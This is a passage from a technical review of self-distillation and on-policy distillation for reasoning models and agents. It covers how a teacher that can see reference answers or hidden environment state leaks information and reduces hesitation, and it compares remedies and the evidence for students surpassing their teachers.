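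In the same studies, the correct reference sometimes helped. When the teacher used thinking mode, Shrestha and Tessier's 4B student did better with the reference on three mathematics competitions, and their 1.7B student did better with it on two. But when they trained the 1.7B model on science problems instead, it did better without the reference on all three science tests.

Zhang and colleagues found that a polished solution added 1.3 points over no reference in a 1.7B Qwen model (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4). This evidence is weak because they tried six versions of the reference, and the gain was not significant after they corrected for that. In SmolLM3, a 3B model from another family, the complete record of the reasoning added 2.0 points halfway through training. By the end, every SmolLM3 student had fallen below the untrained model, but the student trained with the complete record had lost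 less.

The benefit also depended on whether the student used thinking mode. Halfway through training, the SmolLM3 student with the complete reasoning was ahead of the student trained without a reference by two points in thinking mode, but behind it by more than ten points when answering directly.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the Qwen teacher's reference with text of the same length about another problem, including that problem's answer. This lowered the score by about two points, both for polished solutions and for lists of key steps. Shrestha and Tessier found the opposite. Their teacher and student both worked in direct mode, while Zhang and colleagues used a thinking-mode teacher and tested the student in thinking mode. The studies also used different training problems and settings, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result.

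The disagreement about bare answers may have a similar cause. Bare answers did the most harm when Li and colleagues kept teacher and student in the same mode, but worked as well as the full solution in the 4B and 8B experiments of *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, where the teacher was in thinking mode. Learning from a thinking-mode teacher may itself raise scores, which would hide the weakness of the reference. Li and colleagues saw such a gain when they briefly used mixed modes. Average scores across three models rose from 53.5% to 56.2% with the full solution and to 55.4% without it.

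So most of the gain in these experiments doesn't require the correct solution, although the solution sometimes adds a little. This is weaker evidence about agents than it may seem, because the location of a kettle, unlike the answer to a mathematics problem, can't be worked out from the task. The student needs some other source to learn where kettles tend to be in ALFWorld.

### Less hesitation and less checking

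A teacher that is given the solution is unlikely to write "wait" or "maybe". Its scores can therefore train the student to drop such words and sound certain, even though the student still doesn't have the answer.

Suppose the student gives the word "wait" a 10% chance at some point in its reasoning, and the informed teacher gives it 2%. The word's score is log(0.02/0.10) = −1.6, so training makes it less likely. If the student gives "therefore" a 10% chance and the teacher gives it 30%, the word's score is +1.1, so training makes it more likely. Over many problems, the student expresses doubt less often and states conclusions more often.

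*One Symptom, Three Levers* treats this as the main way an informed teacher damages reasoning. The study that found losses of up to 17% in models trained to reason at length also found fewer points where the reasoning could change direction. In another study, a model that taught itself solved more problems on the first attempt (73.4%, up from 71.9%) but fewer within 16 attempts (78.5%, down from 83.6%). The model had become more consistent and less likely to try an unusual approach.

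Li, Xue and colleagues saw the same shift in wording. When a 4B model and its informed teacher both answered directly, the share of answers containing "wait" fell from 31.6% to 18.2%, and the share containing words that signal self-correction fell from 35.7% to 21.0%. With a thinking-mode teacher that also had the solution, the share containing "wait" rose to 47.0%, so a teacher's usual writing style can outweigh the effect of having the solution.

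It is less certain that losing these words causes the lower scores. Zhang and colleagues found that every version of their reference lowered the probability of words such as "wait", "but" and "check". It did so both on short direct attempts, where training helped the student, and on long thinking-mode attempts, where the same references made it worse. The lower probability of these words therefore can't by itself explain the difference.

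The same researchers then removed or reduced the training loss wherever the student had written one of these words. The trained student's use of them changed by around 1% or less, and its accuracy did not improve. This is some evidence against the explanation, but it isn't decisive, because removing the penalty on a word the student has already written doesn't encourage it to reconsider more often.

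For an agent, the equivalent of hesitation is checking, such as opening the microwave to see whether it is empty. A teacher that can see the household never needs to check, so it may discourage checking in the same way, though these experiments can't show whether it does. Unlike a student solving a mathematics problem, an agent has an environment that may correct it. If it goes to the second burner and finds nothing there, the observation reveals the mistake. This helps only if the action can be undone, and an agent that deletes the wrong file without checking may not be able to recover it.

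### Hints in place of answers

One remedy is to give the teacher less information about the answer. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, a large model read each mathematics problem and its solution, then wrote three short descriptions that were not allowed to contain the answer. One named a strategy, one described how to think about the problem without choosing a method, and one gave only the type of problem. For the kettle, comparable hints might be "start with the places where people boil water," "think about where the object is used," and "this is a search task."

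The best hint beat the full solution by 1.4 points with a 4B student and 1.6 points with an 8B student. With a 1.7B student, the full solution was best by 0.3 points. The paper suggests that a weak model may need the worked steps because it can't reconstruct them from a hint, while a stronger one may do better when it isn't restricted to one solution.

Those figures use the best score each student reached on each test during training, which favors lucky results. The researchers repeated the comparison with three training runs for two of the hints. Averaged over all the scores recorded during training, both hints did slightly better than the full solution, by about 1.0 point at 4B and 0.5 to 0.6 points at 8B, and both did better in every run at these sizes.

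Hints can also leak answers. A text search found no copies of the answers in the hints, but an audit of 1,200 problems with a language model found hints that gave the answer away in different words. Leaks were rarer in the more general hints, affecting 0.08% of the problem types compared with 1.42% of the strategy hints. They were more common when a weaker 8B model wrote the hints, affecting 4.17% of the strategies.

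Penaloza and colleagues tried a similar reduction, using only the tool names. The full list of tool calls might include a lookup for a customer called Kevin Lau, whose name the student may have to ask for. The tool names alone keep the order of the steps but leave out the customer's name, which the student could otherwise learn to make up.

A hint can also be based on the student's own attempt. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a separate model copies the correct steps of the attempt and rewrites only the wrong ones, in the student's style. The student scored 5.27 points higher when its teacher read this corrected attempt instead of the reference solution. The reference solution changed the teacher's predictions throughout the attempt, including where the student was right, while the corrected attempt changed them mainly at the errors. The method resembles relabeling in this respect, but it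 too has been tested only on mathematics.

### Following the teacher less where it disagrees

DemoPSD leaves the teacher's information alone and moves the training target toward the student where the two disagree. Li and colleagues measure the disagreement at each token with the Jensen–Shannon divergence d, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The student's share in the training target is then

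α = 0.15 × [2σ(βd) − 1],

where σ is the logistic function and β controls how quickly the share rises. The target is proportional to

teacher's probability^(1 − α) × student's probability^α.

DemoPSD therefore doesn't discard any tokens because of disagreement, and the student's share never exceeds 0.15.

That adjustment is small. Suppose the informed teacher gives the stove 95% and the cabinet 5%, while the student gives them 20% and 80%. The disagreement is large, so α is close to 0.15, but the target still gives the stove 91%. A student trained on it would learn to go to the stove almost as often as one trained on the teacher alone.

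Li and colleagues prove that their method reduces leakage, but they define leakage as the squared difference that the reference makes to the log-probabilities of all possible tokens, so a useful correction counts as leakage too. Even with α at its maximum everywhere, leakage by this definition falls by only 28%, since 0.85² is about 0.72.

The results are still better than such a small change would suggest. With it, a 4B model trained on multiple-choice questions averaged 65.1% across four sciences, compared with 63.4% after ordinary self-distillation and 60.5% after reinforcement learning. On harder questions from a different test, GPQA, it scored 54.4%, compared with 46.5% for ordinary self-distillation. Most of that gap came from chemistry, where the score under ordinary self-distillation fell from 40.5% to 28.6% during training, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

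Li and colleagues take the better results on GPQA as a sign of less leakage. But a model can fail on unfamiliar questions for other reasons, and they did not directly check whether it was using shortcuts from the references. The gains also depend on β, which they chose separately for each science. In biology, one of the two values they tried gave the same score as ordinary self-distillation.

Two methods described in *One Symptom, Three Levers* try to measure the influence of the reference more directly than disagreement does:

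- Purified OPSD adds a teacher that reads the answer but not the problem. Whatever this teacher favors must come from the answer and not from reasoning about the problem, so the method subtracts its influence. The student's expressions of uncertainty then remained stable during training.
- AR-OPD compares a teacher that reads the whole solution with one that reads only the first half of the reasoning, without the answer. It keeps 60% of the difference between them. If the half-informed teacher gives the stove 50% and the fully informed one gives it 95%, the target is 50 + 0.6 × 45 = 77%. This reduced the number of shortcuts by more than 20%.

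The evidence for both comes from mathematics, which is also a limitation of the other remedies. AR-OPD also assumes that the student could work out half of the reference alone. That may be true of half a solution, but a fact like a kettle's location may have no comparable half.

### Checking corrections against the history

When the teacher writes out its corrections, they can be checked for leaked facts before training. Each claim about the environment in the teacher's reasons is compared with the student's history. If the teacher writes that the kettle is on the second burner, but the student has never seen the stove, the correction fails the check. In ALFWorld, a program could do much of this by comparing the names of objects and places. Other environments would probably require a language model, since the audit of mathematics hints showed that a text search misses paraphrased answers.

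A softer check approximates Choudhury and Sodhi's constrained teacher. It samples several corrections from the teacher, both with and without the hidden state, and gives each one the weight

log(probability with the hidden state) + λ × log(probability without it).

It then picks a correction at random, favoring those with higher weights. Suppose the informed teacher gives a leaking reason a probability of 60% and a general one 30%, while the uninformed teacher gives them 0.1% and 5%. With λ = 1, their chances are in the ratio 0.6 × 0.001 to 0.3 × 0.05, so the procedure picks the general reason 96% of the time. LEAP didn't use this check because it lacked GPT-4o's probabilities.

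Neither check removes invented reasons. "Kettles are usually on the stove" passes the comparison with the history because it is not about this household in particular. The probability check even favors it, because a teacher without the hidden state might have written the same thing.

A more honest correction would keep the action but give a reason that reflects the student's uncertainty, such as that the kettle could be on the stove or in a cabinet and the stove is quicker to check. To write that reason, the teacher would need to know how likely each place is given the student's history, which the hidden state of a single household doesn't show.

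## When a student can be said to surpass its teacher

*Better than Your Teacher* introduced LEAP, whose 8B student solved far more ALFWorld tasks than GPT-4o, the model that taught it. But GPT-4o had access to the hidden state when it wrote the corrections and not when it was tested. Whether the student surpassed its teacher therefore depends on whether "teacher" means GPT-4o with the hidden state or without it.

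### Three baselines

A student might beat any of three agents:

- the teacher model acting without the privileged information, as the student has to
- the same model acting with the information
- the agent whose recorded runs supplied the information, if it came from another agent

LEAP's results concern only the first. The table shows the best student in each setting.

| Benchmark | Student | Student's score | GPT-4o without the information |
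|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, new households | 8B | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| WebShop (score out of 100) | 8B | 61.8 | 58.4 |
| InterCode | 70B | 71.8% | 71.3% |
| InterCode | 8B | 49.9% | 71.3% |

Choudhury and Sodhi's main results do not include a score for GPT-4o acting with the information. In ALFWorld that score would probably be very high, because the information includes a list of actions that solve the task. LEAP's guarantee only limits how far the student can fall short of this informed teacher, so it neither implies nor rules out that a student does better.

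The comparison with the uninformed GPT-4o is also uneven, because the student had trained on ALFWorld and GPT-4o had only a general prompt. GPT-4o scored 91.7% to the final student's 87.5% on tasks that only require moving one object, but 35.5% to the student's 93.5% on cleaning tasks. Choudhury and Sodhi attribute the student's lead mainly to better searching, but moving an object also requires finding it. Cleaning leaves fewer spare steps for a slow search, which fits their explanation, but cleaning also requires knowing how the game handles sinks, which GPT-4o had no chance to practice.

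The student's lead shrinks where GPT-4o does well without help. In WebShop the lead is 3.4 points, and the largest difference is in choosing the right product options. In InterCode it is half a point, which Choudhury and Sodhi describe as matching the teacher, though the 8B student stayed more than 20 points below the teacher. Choudhury and Sodhi conclude that a strong teacher may be hard to beat even when it has privileged information to pass on.

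### Why imitation might have a cap

There is a simple argument that a student can't do better than the teacher it imitates:

1. Training pushes the student only toward the teacher's choices.
2. A student that makes the same choices in every state performs exactly as well as the teacher.
3. A student that makes different choices performs worse.

These premises imply that the student can at best equal the teacher. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) state the first premise formally in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*. In any state, the student minimizes its divergence from the teacher by matching the teacher's probabilities. A student that had found a better action would therefore learn to give it up.

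*ATOD* (Tan, Zong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that distillation can hold an agent to about its teacher's level. A 4B student was trained by on-policy distillation from a 30B teacher, which had been trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning. The student ended within two points of the teacher on all three benchmarks. On WebShop, this held the student back. It scored 75.0% after distillation, close to the teacher's 75.8%, but 82.0% when trained instead by reinforcement learning without a teacher.

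But each premise can fail. The second holds only if the student and the teacher have the same information. A student of an informed teacher learns an average of that teacher's choices, which may be better than anything the teacher model would do without the extra information. LEAP's student could therefore surpass the uninformed teacher's score by imitation alone.

The third premise fails if the teacher's mistakes are random. Suppose a task has ten steps, the teacher takes the right action with 90% probability at each, and any mistake fails the task. The teacher succeeds in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of runs. A student that has learned the same probabilities but always takes its most likely action succeeds every time. This advantage is modest, because the teacher could do the same.

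The first premise fails when something other than the teacher's preferences determines what the student learns. Training only on the teacher's successful runs is the simplest case. Suppose the teacher chooses equally often between a plan that works 90% of the time and one that works 10% of the time, so it succeeds in half its runs. Of the successful runs, 90% use the better plan. A student that copies those runs uses that plan 90% of the time and succeeds in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of its own runs.

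This works only if success depends on choices the student can copy, not on luck. The evidence from agents is weak so far. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* found no clear benefit from keeping only successful takeovers, and SCoRe's 7B student still performed worse than its teacher after training on selected corrections.

### Information gathered over many tasks

An informed teacher can pass on a different fact in every training task. From such facts, LEAP's student learned where the game tends to put objects. This helps a student only if the facts follow a pattern that also holds in new tasks.

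π-Distill offers a test against the third baseline. The table compares its 8B student with its source agent, DeepSeek V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters. The student's scores are the best from any version of the method, including the on-policy variant.

| Tasks | Student before training | Best student | Source agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 23.6% | 44.1% | 45.0% |
| Shop customer service | 3.4% | 31.1% | 51.3% |
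| Airline customer service | 6.4% | 14.0% | 40.0% |

In travel planning, the student closed 96% of the gap, and the remaining 0.9 points are well within the variation between runs. It closed 58% of the gap on the shop tasks and 23% on the airline tasks, where it had no training. The student's figures are slightly inflated because Penaloza and colleagues used the best average over three consecutive checkpoints.

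So the student matched its source agent in one setting and surpassed it in none. The results for travel planning and the shop may differ because the information covered all 45 travel training tasks but only 300 of the 500 shop tasks. Another possible reason, which the experiments don't separate from the first, is that travel plans have to meet similar requirements each time, while a shop assistant has to find out what each customer wants.

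### Reward from the environment

Reward can make an action more likely even if the teacher would never choose it. SCoRe shows this most clearly because it trains on corrections first and adds reward later. Its 7B student scored 46.1 after the first stage and 52.3 after the second, compared with 51.1 for the 72B teacher.

More corrections probably wouldn't have had the same effect. When Lyu and colleagues doubled the number of these training examples from 5,000 to 10,000, performance didn't clearly improve and sometimes fell slightly. Reinforcement learning on about another 5,000 tasks did improve it, but also used more computation, with 16 attempts per task.

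The student's lead over its teacher is narrow and comes entirely from mathematics. The student averaged 43.8 on the four mathematics benchmarks, above the teacher's 40.6, but 60.8 on the four search benchmarks, below the teacher's 61.5. The 3B student and the Llama student scored below the teacher overall.

This again compares the student with an uninformed teacher, since the 72B model took the test without the reference answers.

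Tan and colleagues' method, ATOD, combines the teacher's scores and the reward throughout training instead of using them one after the other. Each token's weight in training is

κ × (log q − log π) × w + ρ × A,

where log q − log π is the usual score from on-policy distillation, and A measures how much better the run did than other attempts at the same task. As training goes on, κ falls and ρ rises, so the student follows the teacher at first and the reward later. The factor w gives more weight to turns where the student is uncertain or disagrees with the teacher.

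The table gives average success on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of search questions. The two smaller students had a 4B teacher, and the 4B student had the 30B teacher.

| Student | Teacher | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | ATOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 68.9% | 67.7% | 33.2% | 70.6% |
| 1.7B | 68.9% | 64.9% | 40.3% | 71.6% |
| 4B | 68.9% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

All three students surpassed their teachers on average, by 2.2 points, but none did on the search questions, where they trailed by 1.4 to 5.9 points. The leads on the other two benchmarks come from small tests. Every score on those benchmarks is a multiple of 1/128, so each probably has 128 tasks, and the 0.6B student's 6.3-point lead in ALFWorld is a difference of about eight tasks.

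The last row shows why a teacher's score can be a poor standard for judging a student. The 4B student matched its 30B teacher through reinforcement learning alone, without teaching. The two smaller students needed the teacher much more because they rarely succeeded early on and so had little reward to learn from.

### Continuing in the teacher's direction

Other methods aim past the teacher without using reward when they train the student. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, compare the teacher with a reference model, usually the student before training. The change from the reference to the teacher gives a direction, and their method, ExOPD, trains the student to go further in it. The target for each action is proportional to

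teacher's probability × (teacher's probability ÷ reference probability)^(λ − 1).

With λ = 1, this is ordinary on-policy distillation. Suppose there are two actions, and the reference model gives "take" a 20% chance while the teacher gives it 60%. With λ = 1.25, the value Yang, Liu and colleagues used in most experiments, the target for "take" is 70%. The formula would give the same target if "take" were the wrong action, so it relies on the teacher's changes from the reference model being improvements. With λ = 1.5, training sometimes became unstable and performance fell.

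A student trained with ExOPD did surpass a teacher that had started as the same model. Yang, Liu and colleagues trained a 4B model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used it to teach the original version of itself. The teacher scored 46.0%, while the student scored 46.5% after ordinary distillation and 48.0% after ExOPD. To check whether the teacher had stopped training too early, they gave it another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with the 50 steps used for ExOPD. The teacher's score rose to only 46.9%.

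A 4B student did not surpass a 30B teacher. On the same benchmarks, the student scored 42.6% after ordinary distillation and 45.3% after ExOPD, while the teacher scored 59.7%.

In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) retested ExOPD in five student-teacher pairings. It beat ordinary distillation in four, but in the fifth, where the teacher came from a different model family, it scored 44.4%, compared with 50.7% for ordinary distillation.

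Their own method, SD-OPD, uses the teacher even less. They found that the teacher and student differ 3.5 times as much on words of style and formatting as on mathematical content, which means that much of ordinary distillation is copying the teacher's style. SD-OPD instead compares the student with its own earlier version from the first stage of training, before developers taught it to answer questions. It strengthens the changes since then where the teacher's scores favor the same direction, and leaves the other tokens alone. For example, if the student has learned to write "suppose" more often and the teacher would write it more often still, training makes the word more likely.

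On six mathematics benchmarks, an 8B student averaged 76.1% after this training, while its 30B teacher averaged 73.8%. The 8B student averaged 65.7% with ordinary distillation and 67.0% with ExOPD. The 4B and 1.7B students scored below the same teacher, at 70.6% and 53.1%. The teacher was still necessary, because when Fang and colleagues removed the teacher's check in a test with the 1.7B student, the answers shrank to a few tokens and the score fell to zero.

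The 8B student started at 37.0%, but some of its gain may not be new ability. Fang and colleagues tested their students in direct mode, so the student may have partly recovered skills it already had in thinking mode. In one experiment, a student's answers grew from about 1,700 to 6,000 tokens within 20 rounds of training. Adding the student in thinking mode and a student trained by reinforcement learning to the main comparison would help show how much of the gain is new ability.

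### Teachers weaker than the student

If the cap applied to all teaching, a weaker teacher would be useless once the student had caught up with it. Park and colleagues developed On-Policy Reverse Distillation for this case. The reward determines how the student should change, and the teacher affects only the size of some changes.

At each token, let g be the update that reinforcement learning would make to the student's logits, and let d be the direction in which the teacher's own logits moved when it trained by reinforcement learning, scaled to length one. The method replaces g with

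g + λ × (d · g) × d,

which enlarges the part of g that lies along d. If g = (3, 4), d = (1, 0) and λ = 1, the new update is (6, 4). If the teacher moved the opposite way, so that d = (−1, 0), the result is still (6, 4). The teacher's history therefore indicates which preferences matter, while the reward determines which way to change them. Early in training, the method holds back the extra push when the reward and the teacher disagree, because a weak student's first attempts are a less reliable guide.

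The new update is zero only when g is zero, so the teacher doesn't add a separate objective. The best performance the student can eventually reach depends on the reward and the student's own capacity.

Park and colleagues tested this with 4B teachers and 8B students on mathematics and logic puzzles, and also ran tests on code and on agents that use visual tools. The students reached their teachers' level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than ordinary reinforcement learning needed, and then surpassed it, while ordinary distillation leveled off. In another test, one student learned from four specialist teachers and outperformed all four. The tests on visual agents are the most relevant here, although their tasks, such as mazes and spatial questions, are quite different from household or software tasks.

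Two other methods also treat what a small model has learned separately from its overall ability. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains the student on the change that reinforcement learning made in a weaker teacher, rather than on the teacher's final choices. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) creates a new teacher by adding the difference between a better and a worse small model to the logits of the student's base model. This improved the student in mathematics and coding even when all the guiding models were weaker than the student.

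A weak teacher can also help when the student learns from real data too. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a study of models learning to predict text from scratch, a teacher with 0.7 billion parameters and less training raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's accuracy on later tests by 1.3%. The student learned from both the teacher and the text itself, and a low weight on the teacher kept its mistakes from dominating. This illustrates the same way around the first premise, since the teacher wasn't the student's only source, but it isn't evidence about agents.

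### What a fair test needs

A fair test would report the teacher's score both with and without the privileged information. In ALFWorld, the difference would show how much the hidden state helps the teacher, and the student's score would show how much of that gain the student achieves without it. This comparison is less useful when the privileged information is the answer itself, as in SCoRe, because the teacher could get nearly every problem right by copying, and a student shouldn't be expected to match that score.

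The test should also include new types of task. LEAP's new households contain the same six types of chore as the training ones, so a high score there may reflect knowledge of the game. Lyu and colleagues tested an 8B student on longer web searches, where it scored 30.5 and its 72B teacher scored 27.3. Their list of training sources includes WebWalker, one of the four search benchmarks, although they describe these tasks as absent from training. Without WebWalker, the student still leads 26.3 to 23.6. The student also came from a newer generation of models than the teacher, which may explain some of its lead.

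Testing on new tasks can also show that training made a model worse. Penaloza and colleagues took models trained on the shop tasks and tested them on seven sets of search questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning had made the models worse at these questions, while π-Distill had improved both Qwen3 models.

Measuring the teacher's contribution requires a reinforcement-learning baseline. LEAP has none, because Choudhury and Sodhi considered reinforcement learning impractical for agents that write out their reasons, though it has since become common. Tan and colleagues' 4B model reached 76.6% in ALFWorld without a teacher, but their test set and training differ from LEAP's, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

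Finally, the methods should use equal amounts of compute, including the compute used for the teacher. Park and colleagues calculate their savings from the student's updates alone and leave out the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher. That is reasonable if the teacher already exists, but not if someone has to train it for the purpose. The teacher should also get a chance to improve, as it did when Yang, Liu and colleagues trained theirs for an extra 100 steps. GPT-4o and SCoRe's 72B teacher had no such training, but were compared with students that had trained for the test.
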